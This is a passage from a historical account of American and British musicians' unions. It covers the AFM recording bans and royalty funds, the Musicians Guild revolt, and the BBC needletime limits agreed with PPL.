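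Other substitutes were of little use to the record companies. Union rules did not yet cover harmonicas, ocarinas or one-man bands, but the public did not want many records of them. A few instrumentalists recorded secretly under names such as Peter Piper, and some discs came in from Mexico and Cuba. The war prevented the companies from moving their sessions to Europe, as they might have done in peacetime, and Britain's MU helped the AFM by blocking exports of records to North America. When Martin Block, a New York disc jockey, got some British recordings of American tunes from a friend, the AFM briefly struck his station until he stopped playing them.

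### The royalty proposal of February 1943

Under pressure from the Senate, Petrillo presented terms in February 1943. Manufacturers would pay the union a fee on every record, and jukebox operators a fee on every machine. The money would go into a fund to reduce unemployment among musicians and provide free live music. Petrillo argued that the fees would not break wartime wage limits because they would not go to the players on the records.

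The record and transcription companies rejected the plan in a joint letter on 23 February. They objected to supporting people they had never employed, and argued that only Congress could approve what amounted to a private system of unemployment relief. They also pointed out that about four-fifths of the cost would fall on people who bought records to play at home. That was a fair objection, since the union accepted that home listening did not put musicians out of work.

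In March a small label, Musicraft, offered to accept the terms, but the AFM refused, saying unofficially that it did not want to weaken the ban. Musicraft's fees would have been trivial, and its signature would have put little pressure on the larger companies.

Petrillo then inspected the transcription companies' accounts, found that together they took in only about $4 million a year, and dismissed them as "small peanuts". He demanded instead that they refuse to supply any station the union declared unfair. By July he was proposing that a station playing a transcription made by 25 musicians employ 25 musicians. When a member of the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that handled wartime labor disputes, asked what the musicians would do while the disc was playing, Petrillo replied that they would "listen to the music".

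In August Petrillo tried to get money from the broadcasters. Decca, the smallest of the three major record companies, had been negotiating with him on its own. Its lawyer reported that the AFM would return to work for $18 million over five years, paid by commercial users of records, which in practice meant the radio stations. The stations refused immediately, and Petrillo could do little because the ban was not yet hurting them enough.

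### Why Decca broke ranks

Decca had joined in the February letter rejecting direct payments to the union, but it signed a contract dated 20 September 1943 agreeing to make them.

Decca differed from RCA Victor and Columbia in two ways. Mars says that it had been unable to stockpile many recordings, so it was running out of new music sooner. It also had less to fear from the precedent. RCA Victor and Columbia belonged to the companies behind the NBC and CBS radio networks, and Leiter explains that they feared a royalty on records would lead to a similar demand on broadcasting. That might cost them millions of dollars. Decca faced only the royalty of a fraction of a cent per record, and by paying it the company could record with an orchestra while its two larger rivals could not.

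The contract also entitled Decca to any better terms the AFM later gave another company, so Decca would not lose out by settling first. This made it costly for Petrillo to offer RCA Victor or Columbia a discount, because he would have to extend it to companies that had already signed. RCA Victor and Columbia lost more business the longer they held out, with little hope of a better deal.

Within a month, 22 small companies had signed the same contract. Four transcription companies signed on 20 October with some extra protections, including a two-year freeze on studio wages and a promise to keep the fund separate from the union's other money. The National Association of Broadcasters complained that Decca had put them under "such competitive pressure" that they felt obliged to accept a principle they detested.

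TIME credited Decca with half of all American records in 1943, while Wald puts its share at about a quarter. A year later, TIME reported that RCA Victor and Columbia made two-thirds, which would leave no more than a third for all other companies, including Decca. A quarter is therefore more plausible, and it was enough to threaten the other two.

### What the companies agreed to pay

The contract, which the National Association of Broadcasters printed in full, set the fee according to a record's retail price. The last two columns of the table are calculated from that fee schedule.

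| Suggested retail price | Fee per record | Fee as a share of the top price in the band | Fee on 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 35 cents | ¼ cent | 0.7% | $250 |
| Over 35 to 50 cents | ½ cent | 1% | $500 |
| Over 50 to 75 cents | ¾ cent | 1% | $750 |
| Over 75 cents to $1 | 1 cent | 1% | $1,000 |
| Over $1 to $1.50 | 2½ cents | 1.7% | $2,500 |
| Over $1.50 to $2 | 5 cents | 2.5% | $5,000 |
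| Over $2 | 2.5% of sale price | 2.5% | $6,250 at a sale price of $2.50 |

Suppose a fifteen-piece band made a 50-cent record that sold 100,000 copies. The players would have earned about $30 each for a three-hour session, or $450 in all. The company would then have owed the union $500, none of which went to the band. A successful record could therefore raise about as much money for other musicians as its own players earned from the session.

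The contract set the fee on a $2 record at five cents, not the two cents given in *Victorious Caesar Petrillo Talks; Hollywood Waits* (Stone, 1944), a report in the trade paper Motion Picture Herald. Decca paid 2.5 percent only on records priced above $2, though some accounts imply that it paid this rate on all its sales. The fee on a 50-cent record was half a cent, whereas 2.5 percent would have been 1¼ cents.

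Companies paid a fee of 3 percent of their revenue from library transcriptions, which stations rented and could play repeatedly, but no fee on transcriptions for a single broadcast. The fees applied only to new recordings, so the companies could go on selling their old ones without paying, but they had to keep paying on each new recording even after the contract expired.

A fee of half a cent per record would have yielded $635,000 on the 127 million records that Americans bought in 1941. Petrillo predicted as much as $4 million a year after the war, while the broadcasters expected a few hundred thousand. The fees brought in $1,756,435 in 1946 and about $2 million in 1947, according to TIME's *The Pied Piper of Chi*, so both forecasts were far off.

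### The War Labor Board and the President

RCA Victor and Columbia still hoped the government would send the musicians back to work. The transcription companies had taken their case to the War Labor Board in the summer of 1943, and the two record companies joined it that September. The AFM, which had defeated the antitrust suit by showing it was in a labor dispute, now told the Board that there was no dispute. The union's lawyer said its members had simply quit and had "better employment elsewhere". The Board was not convinced and took the case.

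In March 1944 a panel of the Board sided with the companies, two to one. TIME's *Offbeat* reports that the panel found no important unemployment among musicians and thought that records and radio had probably not reduced their work. Petrillo had told the Senate that unemployment was as high as 90 percent in some locals. But the union counted anyone not working full time at music as unemployed, and two out of three members did not depend on music for a living. The panel's finding is convincing for 1944, when the armed forces had taken many players and the union was having trouble filling jobs. It is much harder to reconcile with what happened in the theatres, which had dismissed thousands of musicians before the Depression began.

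In June the full Board ordered the musicians back to work, but it also told the companies to negotiate over contributions to a fund. The companies had therefore lost on the principle they cared about most. Petrillo still refused the order, arguing that accepting it would undo the contracts he already had with 86 companies.

On 4 October Roosevelt sent Petrillo the request that Petrillo had once promised to honor. "What you regard as your loss will be your country's gain," he wrote (quoted in University of Maryland Libraries, *The Recording Ban of 1942*). But he also conceded in the telegram that the ban was "not unduly impeding the war effort". Perkins (1944) pointed out in *Major labor trouble plagues Roosevelt from three fronts* that this left him no means of enforcing the order. Roosevelt also needed labor's support in the presidential election a month later. Petrillo refused, arguing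 that giving in would help only the two companies.

Decca's advantage was now growing. The government was easing the limits on shellac, so Decca could press many more copies of the new songs that its rivals could not record. In October the violinist Jascha Heifetz, who had long recorded only for RCA Victor, signed with Decca, and other stars looked likely to follow. RCA Victor and Columbia gave in on 11 November. RCA Victor was recording again at 1:43 the next afternoon, and Columbia started six hours later.

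Columbia's president blamed "the Government's unwillingness or incapacity to enforce its orders", and RCA Victor's head of recording told Stone that the only alternative was to abandon the record business. Unlike Decca's contract, theirs included a clause that let a company's artists record for others immediately if the AFM struck it again. Petrillo had seen how much pressure a struck company faced when its rivals could still record, and he used the clause to make sure that another strike would drive its stars to them.

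### What the victory cost

The AFM got employers to pay, for the first time, for live work by musicians they had never hired, through concerts that the union arranged. But it had set out to make radio stations employ musicians or pay for the records they used, and the contracts required neither. Mars calls the ban "an overwhelming success", but even the National Association of Broadcasters, which loathed the settlement, acknowledged that it "might be viewed as a victory for broadcasters".

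The ban cost the musicians who refused to record a lot of money. In September 1943 Petrillo estimated their lost wages at about $7 million, but he was trying to show how much his members had sacrificed, and the figure looks too high. At $30 per player per session, it equals about 40 sessions by a fifteen-piece band every day for thirteen months, although some transcription work paid better. If he was even roughly right, recording musicians lost more in the first year than the $4.5 million that the fees raised by the end of 1947. Symphony orchestras, whose records had displaced nobody, gave up royalties that in some cases had supplied a third of their revenue.

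Leiter found very few complaints from the players who lost this income. Most AFM members never recorded, so the ban cost them nothing and might bring them a paid concert. Some 700 New York members did petition against Petrillo in August 1943, but they were objecting to his plan to spend union money on concerts by well-paid symphony players. Their spokesman stressed that they were not fighting the ban.

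In a Gallup poll in late summer 1942, 73 percent of respondents wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo and 12 percent did not. Newspapers called him a dictator, and he covered his office walls with their cartoons. The record companies still paid the union, because they could not make the records they needed without its members. Public support had not been enough to save the theatre orchestras, even though the Music Defense League had collected two million signatures. Public anger at the union later led Congress to pass laws in 1946 and 1947 that restricted what the union could demand and outlawed its control of the fund.

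Some historians also blame the ban for the decline of the big bands. Mars argues that the shortage of band records in the middle of the swing era helped singers such as Sinatra take over. The University of Oregon agrees that the ban accelerated the change but lists the war as another cause. Neither offers much evidence beyond the timing. By January 1943, 18 percent of AFM members were in the armed forces, and the shellac shortage would have limited new band records even without the ban. The bands could still play live on the radio. A better test would be to compare Decca's bands, which could record again from September 1943, with those at RCA Victor and Columbia, which had to wait another fourteen months. If a lack of new records caused the decline, Decca's bands should have declined less.

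## The royalty fund and the revolt of the recording musicians, 1946 to 1962

### What the royalties bought

The AFM put the royalties it won in the 1942 strike into its Recording and Transcription Fund, and between 1947 and 1950 it spent nearly all of the $4.5 million on free public concerts. Leiter counts almost 19,000 performances, in places such as veterans' hospitals and public schools. Dances for teenagers were the most common kind, and symphony concerts were the least common.

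The national office divided the fund among the locals according to their membership. In the first round, in February 1947, each local received $10.43 per member, except that the three largest received only $2 for each member beyond their first 5,000. Each local then proposed a programme and, once the national office had approved it, hired its own members to play.

A member whom the local never hired received nothing from the fund. It paid for about 450,000 individual engagements, at an average of roughly $10 each, when a three-hour recording session paid $41.25. The $2 million that came in during 1947 amounted to about $9 for each of the union's 216,000 members. Only about 32,400 of them lived entirely from music. If the fund had paid those players alone, each would have received about $62, the pay for one and a half recording sessions. More than 86,000 members no longer played at all, but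 they added to their local's share as long as they stayed in good standing.

The American Federation of Musicians later described the fund as the largest single employer of live musicians in the world. It may have hired the most people, but it did not pay them much. In 1949 American radio stations paid their 2,450 staff musicians $10.75 million, about seven times what the fund spent in an average year. Some members complained that their locals gave the work to favourites instead of the unemployed, though Leiter attributes many of these complaints to disgruntled members.

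### The Lea Act

By then Congress was losing patience with Petrillo, mainly because he had forced a children's orchestra off NBC. The network had broadcast summer concerts from the National Music Camp at Interlochen, Michigan, since 1930. In July 1942 Petrillo made NBC cancel them, on the grounds that its contract allowed only professional musicians on the air. NBC filled the time with its own studio orchestra and hired no additional musicians. Petrillo then boasted in the union's journal that no school band would play on the networks again without the AFM's permission. The camp's president sent the article to the Senate.

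Broadcasters objected to more expensive union demands. When amateurs or a navy band played on the air, the AFM often required the station to pay a "standby" band of union members as well. It also assigned stations a quota of staff musicians. KSTP in St. Paul resisted its quota through an eleven-month strike before giving in.

The Lea Act of April 1946 made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to force a broadcaster to:

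- hire more people than it needed, or pay money instead of hiring them;
- pay twice for the same service, or pay for work that nobody did;
- keep noncommercial educational programmes or foreign broadcasts off the air;
- pay a charge for making or using records, or accept limits on their use.

The last of these did the most damage to Petrillo's original plan. He had called the 1942 strike to get jobs or money from the stations that played records, and now he could go to prison for demanding either. The royalty survived because the record companies paid it, although Leiter notes that nobody tested in court whether the Act covered the royalty.

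Petrillo challenged the law at WAAF, a Chicago station with three staff musicians. He asked it to hire three more, and when it refused, he called the three out on strike. According to the government, the switchboard operator and another woman in the office then did the musicians' work. A federal judge struck the law down, but the Supreme Court restored it in June 1947 by five votes to three. The same judge later acquitted Petrillo for lack of proof that he had coerced the station. The AFM nevertheless gave up its standby fees, and over the following years stations employed far fewer staff musicians. By 1949 only 501 of the more than 2,100 licensed stations employed musicians all year round.

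### The Taft-Hartley Act and the ban of 1948

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 rewrote labor law for every American industry, and its rules on welfare funds happened to outlaw the AFM's fund. Employers and the union now had to share control of such a fund equally, and its money could go only to employees of the companies that paid into it. The AFM ran its fund alone, and most of the musicians who benefited had never worked for a record company. When the recording contracts expired at the end of the year, the companies could not lawfully renew them unchanged.

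Petrillo had already told Congress how he would respond to such a law: "Now Congressmen, make a law to make us go to work." On 1 January 1948 his members stopped recording again. He said they would never return and that the union might make its own records, but a union monopoly on instrumental recordings would have violated antitrust law.

The large companies had prepared much better than in 1942. They had stockpiled enough master recordings to issue new records for several years, and lacked only newly written songs. They would have lost money if Petrillo had lifted the ban immediately. Some musicians recorded secretly under false names, and more records came in from abroad. The small companies had no such reserves, but they could not settle the dispute for the whole industry.

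The two sides agreed on terms on 14 December. They had little reason to prolong the dispute, since the companies had been paying the royalty for years and mainly needed a lawful way to continue. Accounts differ on who delayed the agreement. Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), a history by the organization the settlement created, blames the companies for refusing to look for a legal alternative. Leiter describes Petrillo as initially unwilling to change the fund or share control of it.

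Under the settlement, companies paid between 1 and 2.5 percent of a record's retail price into a new Music Performance Trust Fund, run by an independent trustee. The companies chose the first trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, and the Secretary of Labor would choose his successors. The fund could hire musicians who did not belong to the union, and its concerts had to be free. Because the fund's stated purpose was to benefit the public, the rule about employees of the contributing companies apparently did not apply. The Attorney General and the Labor Department's chief lawyer both accepted the arrangement.

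Rosenbaum liked how the old fund had worked and copied most of it, including the allocations to locals. So although the AFM had lost legal control of the money, the new fund still used it for nearly everything the union had wanted. Studio wages did not rise. Berliner (2016), in *Another Take on James Petrillo*, points out that recording musicians spent a third of the 1940s on strike, but all the royalties went to a fund for other people. Berliner began playing sessions in the early 1960s and knew some of the musicians who later rebelled.

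### How the fund grew at the recording musicians' expense

Petrillo next applied the royalty to television. Leiter describes a 1951 agreement under which the networks would pay the fund 5 percent of their receipts from leasing filmed programmes. In *For the Record* (Burlingame 1997), a history published by the Recording Musicians Association, players recall harsher terms, with a charge of 5 percent of a programme's whole budget due before the producer could hire any musicians and again for every rerun. On a half-hour programme that cost $50,000, the charge came to $2,500, enough to pay sixty musicians for a three-hour session at the rate for making records.

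A few producers paid, including the makers of *I Love Lucy*. Most bought or built libraries of music recorded in England, Germany or Mexico, which they could use repeatedly without paying American musicians or the fund. By 1955, according to Burlingame, four-fifths of filmed television programmes used music recorded overseas. If the players remembered the charge correctly, the fund led producers to use more canned music, the practice for which it was meant to compensate musicians.

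The union also took money that recording musicians would otherwise have received. In 1954 the record companies granted a 10 percent raise, the first in eight years, and all of it went into the fund. In June 1955, Petrillo and the AFM's executive board redirected the $25 payment that each musician on a film score had received when the studio sold the film to television. One estimate put the Los Angeles players' losses at $2.5 million in nine months.

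The raise was worth about $4 a session to each player. A 1956 Reader's Digest article, which Burlingame quotes, reported that the fund had paid $2,080,000 to 179,000 people the year before. They received an average of $11.60 each, less than a Los Angeles musician gave up in three sessions.

### Cecil Read and the Musicians Guild

Cecil Read, who had played first trumpet on the soundtrack of *Oklahoma!*, was vice president of the Los Angeles local. In January 1956 he went to New York to ask Petrillo and the executive board to reverse the diversions. As Read remembered it, Petrillo replied, "I would kill before I would let anyone touch that fund," then added that he was not a killing man.

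The Los Angeles local had little hope of outvoting Petrillo. It had 16,500 of the AFM's 260,000 members, and the many small locals had enough votes at the union's conventions to defeat the large ones. Most members of the small locals were part-time players, and they had good reason to keep the fund as it was. On 27 February about 2,800 Los Angeles members met at the Hollywood Palladium, shouted down their own president, whom they considered loyal to Petrillo, and replaced him with Read. The AFM tried and expelled Read and twelve of his supporters, and its June convention upheld the expulsions.

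Read's supporters then raised $260,000 and filed four lawsuits claiming more than $15 million in damages. Part of the money came from passing an envelope around at recording sessions for each player to put in a dollar, though Frank Sinatra put in a hundred. Rosenbaum responded with a suit, *Rosenbaum v. Melnikoff* (1958), asking a New York court to declare the trust agreements valid. He named as defendants about 40 musicians, nine record manufacturers, and some thirteen distributors of films for television.

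The musicians won an important procedural victory in the California Supreme Court in *Atkinson v. Superior Court* (1957), and in June 1958 the U.S. Supreme Court turned away appeals by the networks and the AFM. Burlingame reports that the lawsuits stopped reuse and royalty payments into the fund while the cases were pending. The lawsuits were eventually settled for about $3.5 million, and the diverted raises went back to the players.

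In February 1958 the AFM called a strike against the major film studios, and 300 musicians on staff contracts walked out. The following month Read's group left the AFM and founded the Musicians Guild of America. Even some sympathizers considered this a mistake. Max Herman, who had managed Read's campaign for vice president, stayed in the AFM. Marl Young, a pianist and the first Black member of the local's board, also stayed and warned that employers could "just murder you" once a union split.

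Petrillo announced his retirement in May. In July the studio musicians voted, 580 to 484, to let the Guild bargain for them. The Guild soon ended the strike with a contract that guaranteed at least one recording session for every thirteen episodes of a filmed television series. In return, the studios no longer had to pay the 5 percent charge. Musicians also gained the right to vote on their own contract, a right the AFM had never given them.

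The Guild gave up other musicians' jobs and future income to win this breakthrough. The studios disbanded their staff orchestras and hired players by the session instead. The AFM complained that the contract also abandoned reuse payments, which the Los Angeles players had accused Petrillo of taking. But recording work returned from abroad. Within two years, according to Burlingame, foreign soundtracks had almost disappeared from American television. The Guild was only partly responsible, because the AFM had separately negotiated $2 million in guaranteed wages from Revue, the producer of *Wagon Train*, and the success of Henry Mancini's music for *Peter Gunn* had also made producers want original scores.

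Competition from the Guild forced the AFM to change quickly. Petrillo's successor, Herman Kenin, abolished the president's power to overrule the union's laws, dropped the 5 percent charge and returned the diverted raises on records, by then worth 21 percent. In 1959 the AFM set up a pension fund for freelance players. It won back the right to represent the studio musicians in September 1960, by 473 votes to 408, and two months later obtained six recording sessions for every thirteen one-hour episodes. Young had feared that employers would exploit the split, and the Guild's first contract partly supports that fear. By 1960, however, the studios were offering more than either union had obtained in 1958.

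The Guild still had contracts with a few television producers and record companies, but when its leaders went to New York in 1961 to recruit, only a handful of musicians joined. The AFM's lawyer approached them there and proposed a settlement. Kenin set out the terms in a letter of 5 September 1961:

- The AFM would try to renegotiate its record contracts so that half the money going to the trust fund went to the musicians on the records.
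- It would seek reuse payments for musicians in every other kind of recording.
- It would take back everyone it had expelled, with full rights, and cancel their fines.
- Musicians would vote on the contracts they worked under.
- By April 1962, recording musicians in Los Angeles would have an elected committee to advise the union's negotiators.

The Guild accepted and dissolved.

### Who had earned the money?

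Petrillo's supporters had a reasonable case for sharing the royalty with live players. Session players had already received a fee, while live players who lost work to records got nothing. The session players also could not have won the royalty by themselves. Record companies could not easily replace them because the AFM controlled so much of the other work in music, and any player who broke the ban risked losing that work.

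The recording musicians answered that they had made the records and also given up their wages during both strikes. They objected to paying members, most of whom had other jobs. Read called the fund Petrillo's "personal political slush fund". Justin Gordon, a saxophonist who helped lead the revolt, told Burlingame that some locals handed out the money without putting on a concert.

How the fund divided its money makes that suspicion understandable. Under the 1947 formula, a local with 16,500 members would have received about $4.55 per member, less than half the rate for small locals. Musicians in the recording centres generated most of the money but got the least back per member, while the small locals that controlled the conventions did best. But from 1949 Rosenbaum administered the money, and Petrillo could not legally spend it as he pleased. A formula that favoured small places also made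 sense for a fund meant to bring live music to the whole country.

The fund was also poorly suited to compensating the people whom recordings had displaced. It gave nothing to a cinema pianist who lost her job in 1929 and left the union, while a dentist who joined in 1946 and played at weekends counted in full towards his local's allocation.

The union had a decent reason to share the royalties of 1943 and 1948. Companies had never paid this money to anyone before, and the union had demanded it specifically to help musicians without work. The argument for sharing is much weaker for the 1954 raise, which was pay for doing a session, and for the $25 film payments, which had already belonged to the players. Petrillo took both from a minority that had no vote on its own contracts, and these diversions turned resentment into a revolt.

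### Where the money goes now

Kenin's promise to share the record royalty led to the Sound Recording Special Payments Fund. *The Sound Recording Special Payments Fund*, a guide by CFM Local 820, the AFM's branch in Newfoundland and Labrador, dates it to 1964. Record companies contribute about three cents per physical copy sold, and the fund pays the players decreasing amounts over five years. The branch calculates that four musicians who record a twelve-song album can receive more than $7,000 between them.

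Film musicians got a similar fund in 1972. Producers contribute part of what a film earns after its first release, from sources such as streaming, airlines and home video, and each player's share depends on their pay for the original sessions. This works better than the 5 percent charge the players described, because a producer owes nothing until the film brings in more money. *There may be a check with your name on it* (Castillo, 2026) adds that streaming can keep an old television film earning indefinitely.

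Kenin had promised to seek reuse payments in every field, but the union had less success with reruns of filmed television programmes. In 1980 some 5,000 Los Angeles musicians struck for these payments alongside the actors. The actors settled after eleven weeks and crossed the musicians' picket lines, and the New York local let its members record film scores. The musicians returned to work after 167 days without winning the payments.

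Session players have also gained from digital royalties. The AFM and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA share a fund that pays these royalties to musicians and backing singers who are not the featured artists on a recording. According to SAG-AFTRA, more than 42,000 people received an average of about $1,500 each in 2020. Bandleaders failed in the 1930s to secure a lasting right to control the broadcasting of their records, but even unnamed backing players now receive some income when digital services play recordings they performed on.

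| Fund | Who receives the money | Recent amount |
|---|---|---|
| Music Performance Trust Fund | Musicians who play free concerts | $4.6 million in grants, 2024–25 |
| Sound Recording Special Payments Fund | Players on union recordings | Millions of dollars a year |
| Film Musicians Secondary Markets Fund | Players on film and television scores | More than $140 million in a year |
| AFM and SAG-AFTRA digital royalty fund | Session musicians and backing singers | $91 million in 2023 |

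Hoffmann's *Money After the Credits* gives the film figure, and Griffin's *AFM & SAG-AFTRA Fund Distributes Record $91 Million in Royalties* (2023) gives the digital one. The film fund alone now takes in about thirty times as much as the trust fund spends on concerts. In 1961 the two sides agreed to split the record royalty equally, but most of the later money went to the people who made the recordings.

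The trust fund still supports concerts, though on a smaller scale. The Music Performance Trust Fund's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 4,728 performances, with grants averaging about $970 each and local sponsors sharing the cost. Those grants would have covered one player's pay for about 9,400 standard recording sessions at the current rate of $488.29. The royalties of 1947 would have covered more than 48,000 at the rate of the time, so by this measure the fund is about a fifth of its former size.

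Falling record sales have hurt both funds that depend on them. Allegro's *Cracking the Digital Code* (2009) warned session musicians that their special payments would shrink along with CD sales. The American Federation of Musicians' *New Recording Agreement* (2017) announced that the union had won both funds a share of interactive streaming revenue for the first time. The trust fund has since more than doubled the number of events it supports, from just over 2,000 in 2018–19, though better-paying contracts may not be the only reason. Three record companies supply about 97 percent of the royalties it receives, so it depends heavily on what the union can negotiate with them.

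## British limits on broadcast records and the library music embargo

American record companies could not control how radio stations used a record after its sale, so the AFM's only means of resistance was to stop making records. In 1933 a British court gave record companies that control, and from 1946 the MU influenced how they used it. Until 1988 the companies limited the hours per week that the BBC could play their records, an arrangement that broadcasters called needletime.

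In 1965 the MU also banned its members from recording library music, the stock recordings that publishers make for film and television producers. Publishers held their sessions in continental Europe instead, and the union lifted the ban in 1978.

### The Carwardine ruling

In February 1933 Stephen Carwardine played a record of an Auber overture in his Bristol restaurant. The Gramophone Company, part of the EMI group, had issued the record and sued him. British record companies had held copyright in their recordings since 1911. Carwardine had not copied the record, but the judge held that the company also had "the sole right to use that record for a performance in public", as Williamson (2014) recounts in *Cooperation and Conflict*.

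In 1909 the Gramophone Company had argued the opposite, telling a government committee that public playing was good advertising and that anyone who bought a record should be free to play it in public. By 1933 it needed the money, because the two companies that merged to form EMI in 1931 had lost 90 percent of their turnover in the previous two years. Meanwhile, a society of songwriters and music publishers was earning hundreds of thousands of pounds a year from public performances.

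EMI and Decca, which dominated the British market, founded Phonographic Performance Limited (PPL) in May 1934 to license the public playing of their records. The BBC, then Britain's only broadcaster, had been getting its records free, at first in return for announcing their catalogue numbers. Its first agreement with PPL, which ran from January 1935, cost £20,000 a year and let each BBC station play records for 14 hours a week. The BBC could play a new record no more than once a day in its first week and twice a day after that.

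The MU had little involvement in this. Few of its members made records, and the BBC did not yet play many. PPL offered performers 20 percent of its net income and chose to pay them directly rather than through the union.

### How the union limited a licence it had not signed

The MU became interested in broadcast records as the BBC played more of them. At its 1945 conference it set out to limit the public use of records, obtain payments for that use, and gain some control over PPL's licences. PPL conceded all three in 1946. It promised to gradually reduce the hours of records the BBC could broadcast, give the union a share of its income, and set licence conditions that would stop dance halls and other venues from replacing musicians with records. PPL therefore began its post-war talks with the BBC already committed to cutting the hours, which dismayed the BBC.

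*Negotiating needletime* (Cloonan, 2016) attributes the union's influence to its leverage over both the BBC and the record companies. The BBC filled much of its airtime with live music and employed more musicians than anyone else in the country. The record companies needed musicians in their studios and had just seen the AFM shut down American recording for more than two years. In December 1946, a BBC manager circulated a memo about the union's close links with the AFM.

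In a 1971 paper, *Radio's Bridle*, the BBC's head of copyright, R. G. Walford, described how the threat worked. The MU repeatedly told PPL that if it allowed the BBC too many hours of records, union members would refuse to make them. PPL took this seriously, and in 1970 it told the minister responsible for broadcasting that a strike would put £5 million of exports at risk. The BBC and PPL often argued about which of them had to get the union's approval for a deal that the union would not sign.

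Cloonan doubts that a British recording strike was ever likely, but the companies did not want to risk one. The MU's members therefore kept their session fees, while the union benefited from a strike in which other musicians had given up theirs.

The MU also had more leverage than Petrillo, who had no labor to withhold from American stations that employed no musicians. In Britain, the BBC both played the records and employed the most musicians, and a single company could legally limit how many records the BBC played.

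PPL had its own reason to agree in 1946, since the record companies believed that people who heard a record on the radio would not buy it. They gradually changed their minds, and by 1950 PPL was telling the BBC and the union that fewer hours would hurt sales, although some in the industry still worried about overexposure decades later. As the companies became keener on airplay, the union's threat became more important in keeping the limits low.

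### The hours and the fees

Cloonan compiled the terms of each agreement from BBC files. The fees below also covered separate allowances for television, regional and overseas services.

| Period | Weekly hours of records on national radio | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1935–37 | 14 per station | £20,000 |
| From 1941 | 21 per station | £40,000 |
| From 1947 | 30, then 26, then 22 | £65,000 |
| From 1952 | 22 across three stations | £70,000 |
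| From 1964 | 75 | £335,500 |
| From 1968 | 82 | £400,062 |
| From 1978 | 127 | £1.12 million |
| 1984–85 | 162 | £5 million |

The cuts after 1947 were probably harsher than they look. Cloonan lists the hours under the Home Service, one of three national stations, but Williamson describes a limit on all the BBC's networks together. The 1952 agreement also divided the same 22 hours among the three stations. If the limit covered all three, each had an average of about seven hours a week, a third of its wartime allowance.

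The agreements were very detailed. In the early 1970s, if rain washed out one day of a cricket Test match, the records that the BBC played to fill the time did not count towards its allowance, but they did count if rain washed out two days.

When needletime began to rise, the MU demanded jobs in return. In 1964 it accepted another 47 hours a week, and the BBC agreed to set up a training orchestra for about 65 young players, which ran from 1966 to 1977. In 1978 BBC local radio got more needletime in exchange for a guarantee of more work for live musicians. The agreement for 1981 to 1985 also came with guaranteed spending on musicians.

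The limits helped the musicians in 1980, when the BBC planned to close five of its eleven orchestras and its musicians went on strike for nine weeks. Records were the obvious substitute, but PPL told the BBC that it could not have extra hours "to fill gaps caused by the withdrawal of musicians' labour". The BBC kept three of the five orchestras and made better payments to the musicians it dismissed. It must be rare in labor disputes for a group of employers to stop another employer from using their product to break a strike, but the record companies had their own relations with the union to consider.

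### An eighth of PPL's income

The 1946 agreement gave the MU 10 percent of PPL's net income for two years and 12.5 percent after that. The money was for the unnamed session players on records, while another 20 percent went to the featured artists through their record companies. The union did not pass its share on to the session players. Often nobody had kept a list of who played on a record, and the players did not always know which company they were recording for. The MU also believed, like the AFM, that recording hurt most of its members, who played live, so it decided to spend the money "for the benefit of all musicians".

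The first payment, about £15,000, arrived in 1951. PPL barred the union from using the money in a trade dispute or against the record companies' interests, and allowed it to spend no more than 5 percent, later 10 percent, on running the union. Some members worried that theirs would become a "yellow" union, one that depends on employers for its existence. The money sat in a special account for several years.

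When the MU did start spending, early recipients included its own benevolent fund, a series of May Day dances and a military band in Bournemouth. In 1959 it decided to use much of the money to create work, with the AFM's trust fund as a model. In 1964 it advertised for an official to run a campaign called Keep Music Live. The campaign made many small grants for local events. It also helped some famous institutions through financial trouble, including the London Symphony Orchestra and Ronnie Scott's Jazz Club, which both received loans in the early 1980s.

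By 1987 the payment had reached £1.3 million a year, which implies a net income for PPL of about £10.4 million. The MU therefore had a financial interest in the broadcasting of records, which it was trying to restrict. The extra hours of needletime in 1964 cost the BBC £172,000 a year, of which the union stood to receive up to £21,500 after PPL deducted its expenses. Even so, in 1970 a senior MU official campaigned for the union's leadership on a promise to oppose all needletime.

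Williamson finds little evidence that members objected to this collective spending at the time, while recording musicians in Los Angeles had revolted against a similar fund in 1956. One likely reason for the difference is that Petrillo had also diverted raises and film payments that his players considered their own. PPL's payment was voluntary, and British session players had no legal claim to it.

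### Pirates, Radio 1 and the commercial stations

From early 1964, pirate stations broadcast pop records around the clock from ships off the British coast. They ignored PPL or applied for licences, which it refused under pressure from the MU. In 1965 Manx Radio, a legal station on the Isle of Man, challenged PPL before the Performing Right Tribunal, which settled disputes over licences, and won the right to fill half its airtime with records. A 1967 law made it a crime to supply the ships.

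The BBC launched Radio 1 that September to replace the pirates, but PPL and the union allowed only seven more hours of records a week for Radio 1 and Radio 2 combined. The two stations had to share programmes in the evening. Disc jockeys talked to fill time, which annoyed listeners, and BBC dance orchestras played their own versions of the hits. Kenny Everett, a disc jockey who had come from the pirates, complained on air about "grotty musicians" and joked about a singer called Rita Blunge performing "Strawberry Fields Forever".

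Copyright fees, as well as union pressure, limited how many records the BBC played. Johnny Beerling, who later ran Radio 1, told Connected Histories of the BBC (2017) that the pirate stations had an advantage because they paid no copyright fees, while the BBC had a limited budget for them. He thought the system "barmy" because record companies paid people to persuade the BBC to play the same records that PPL was rationing.

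Commercial radio began in 1973 on far more generous terms. Each station could play records for half its airtime, up to nine hours a day, or 63 hours a week. The BBC's four national networks shared 97 hours a week, so any two commercial stations together could play more records than all of BBC national radio. Commercial stations paid PPL 3 percent of their advertising revenue in the first year, rising by a percentage point in each of the next four, and had to spend at least another 3 percent on live music.

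The MU had less power over the commercial stations because they did not depend on live music as the BBC did, and they had no interest in the health of the music profession. Their trade association took PPL to the tribunal in 1980 and lost, then won lower rates in 1986. By February 1988, PPL seemed ready to sell more hours. According to Hansard (1988), a Home Office minister told Parliament that PPL did not consider the nine-hour limit "immutable" but would expect substantial payment for any increase.

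### The 1988 competition inquiry

Margaret Thatcher's government wanted many more radio stations, and a 1987 policy paper wrongly suggested that some stations were paying PPL more than £30 for each record they played. *Broadcasting of Records* (Godfrey, 1988), a letter from the trade secretary's office to the Treasury, enclosed PPL's own figures. London's Capital Radio paid the most, £17.40 for a three-minute single, and the average was £1.26. On average, stations paid PPL 4.26 percent of their advertising revenue to play records, which filled nearly 40 percent of their airtime.

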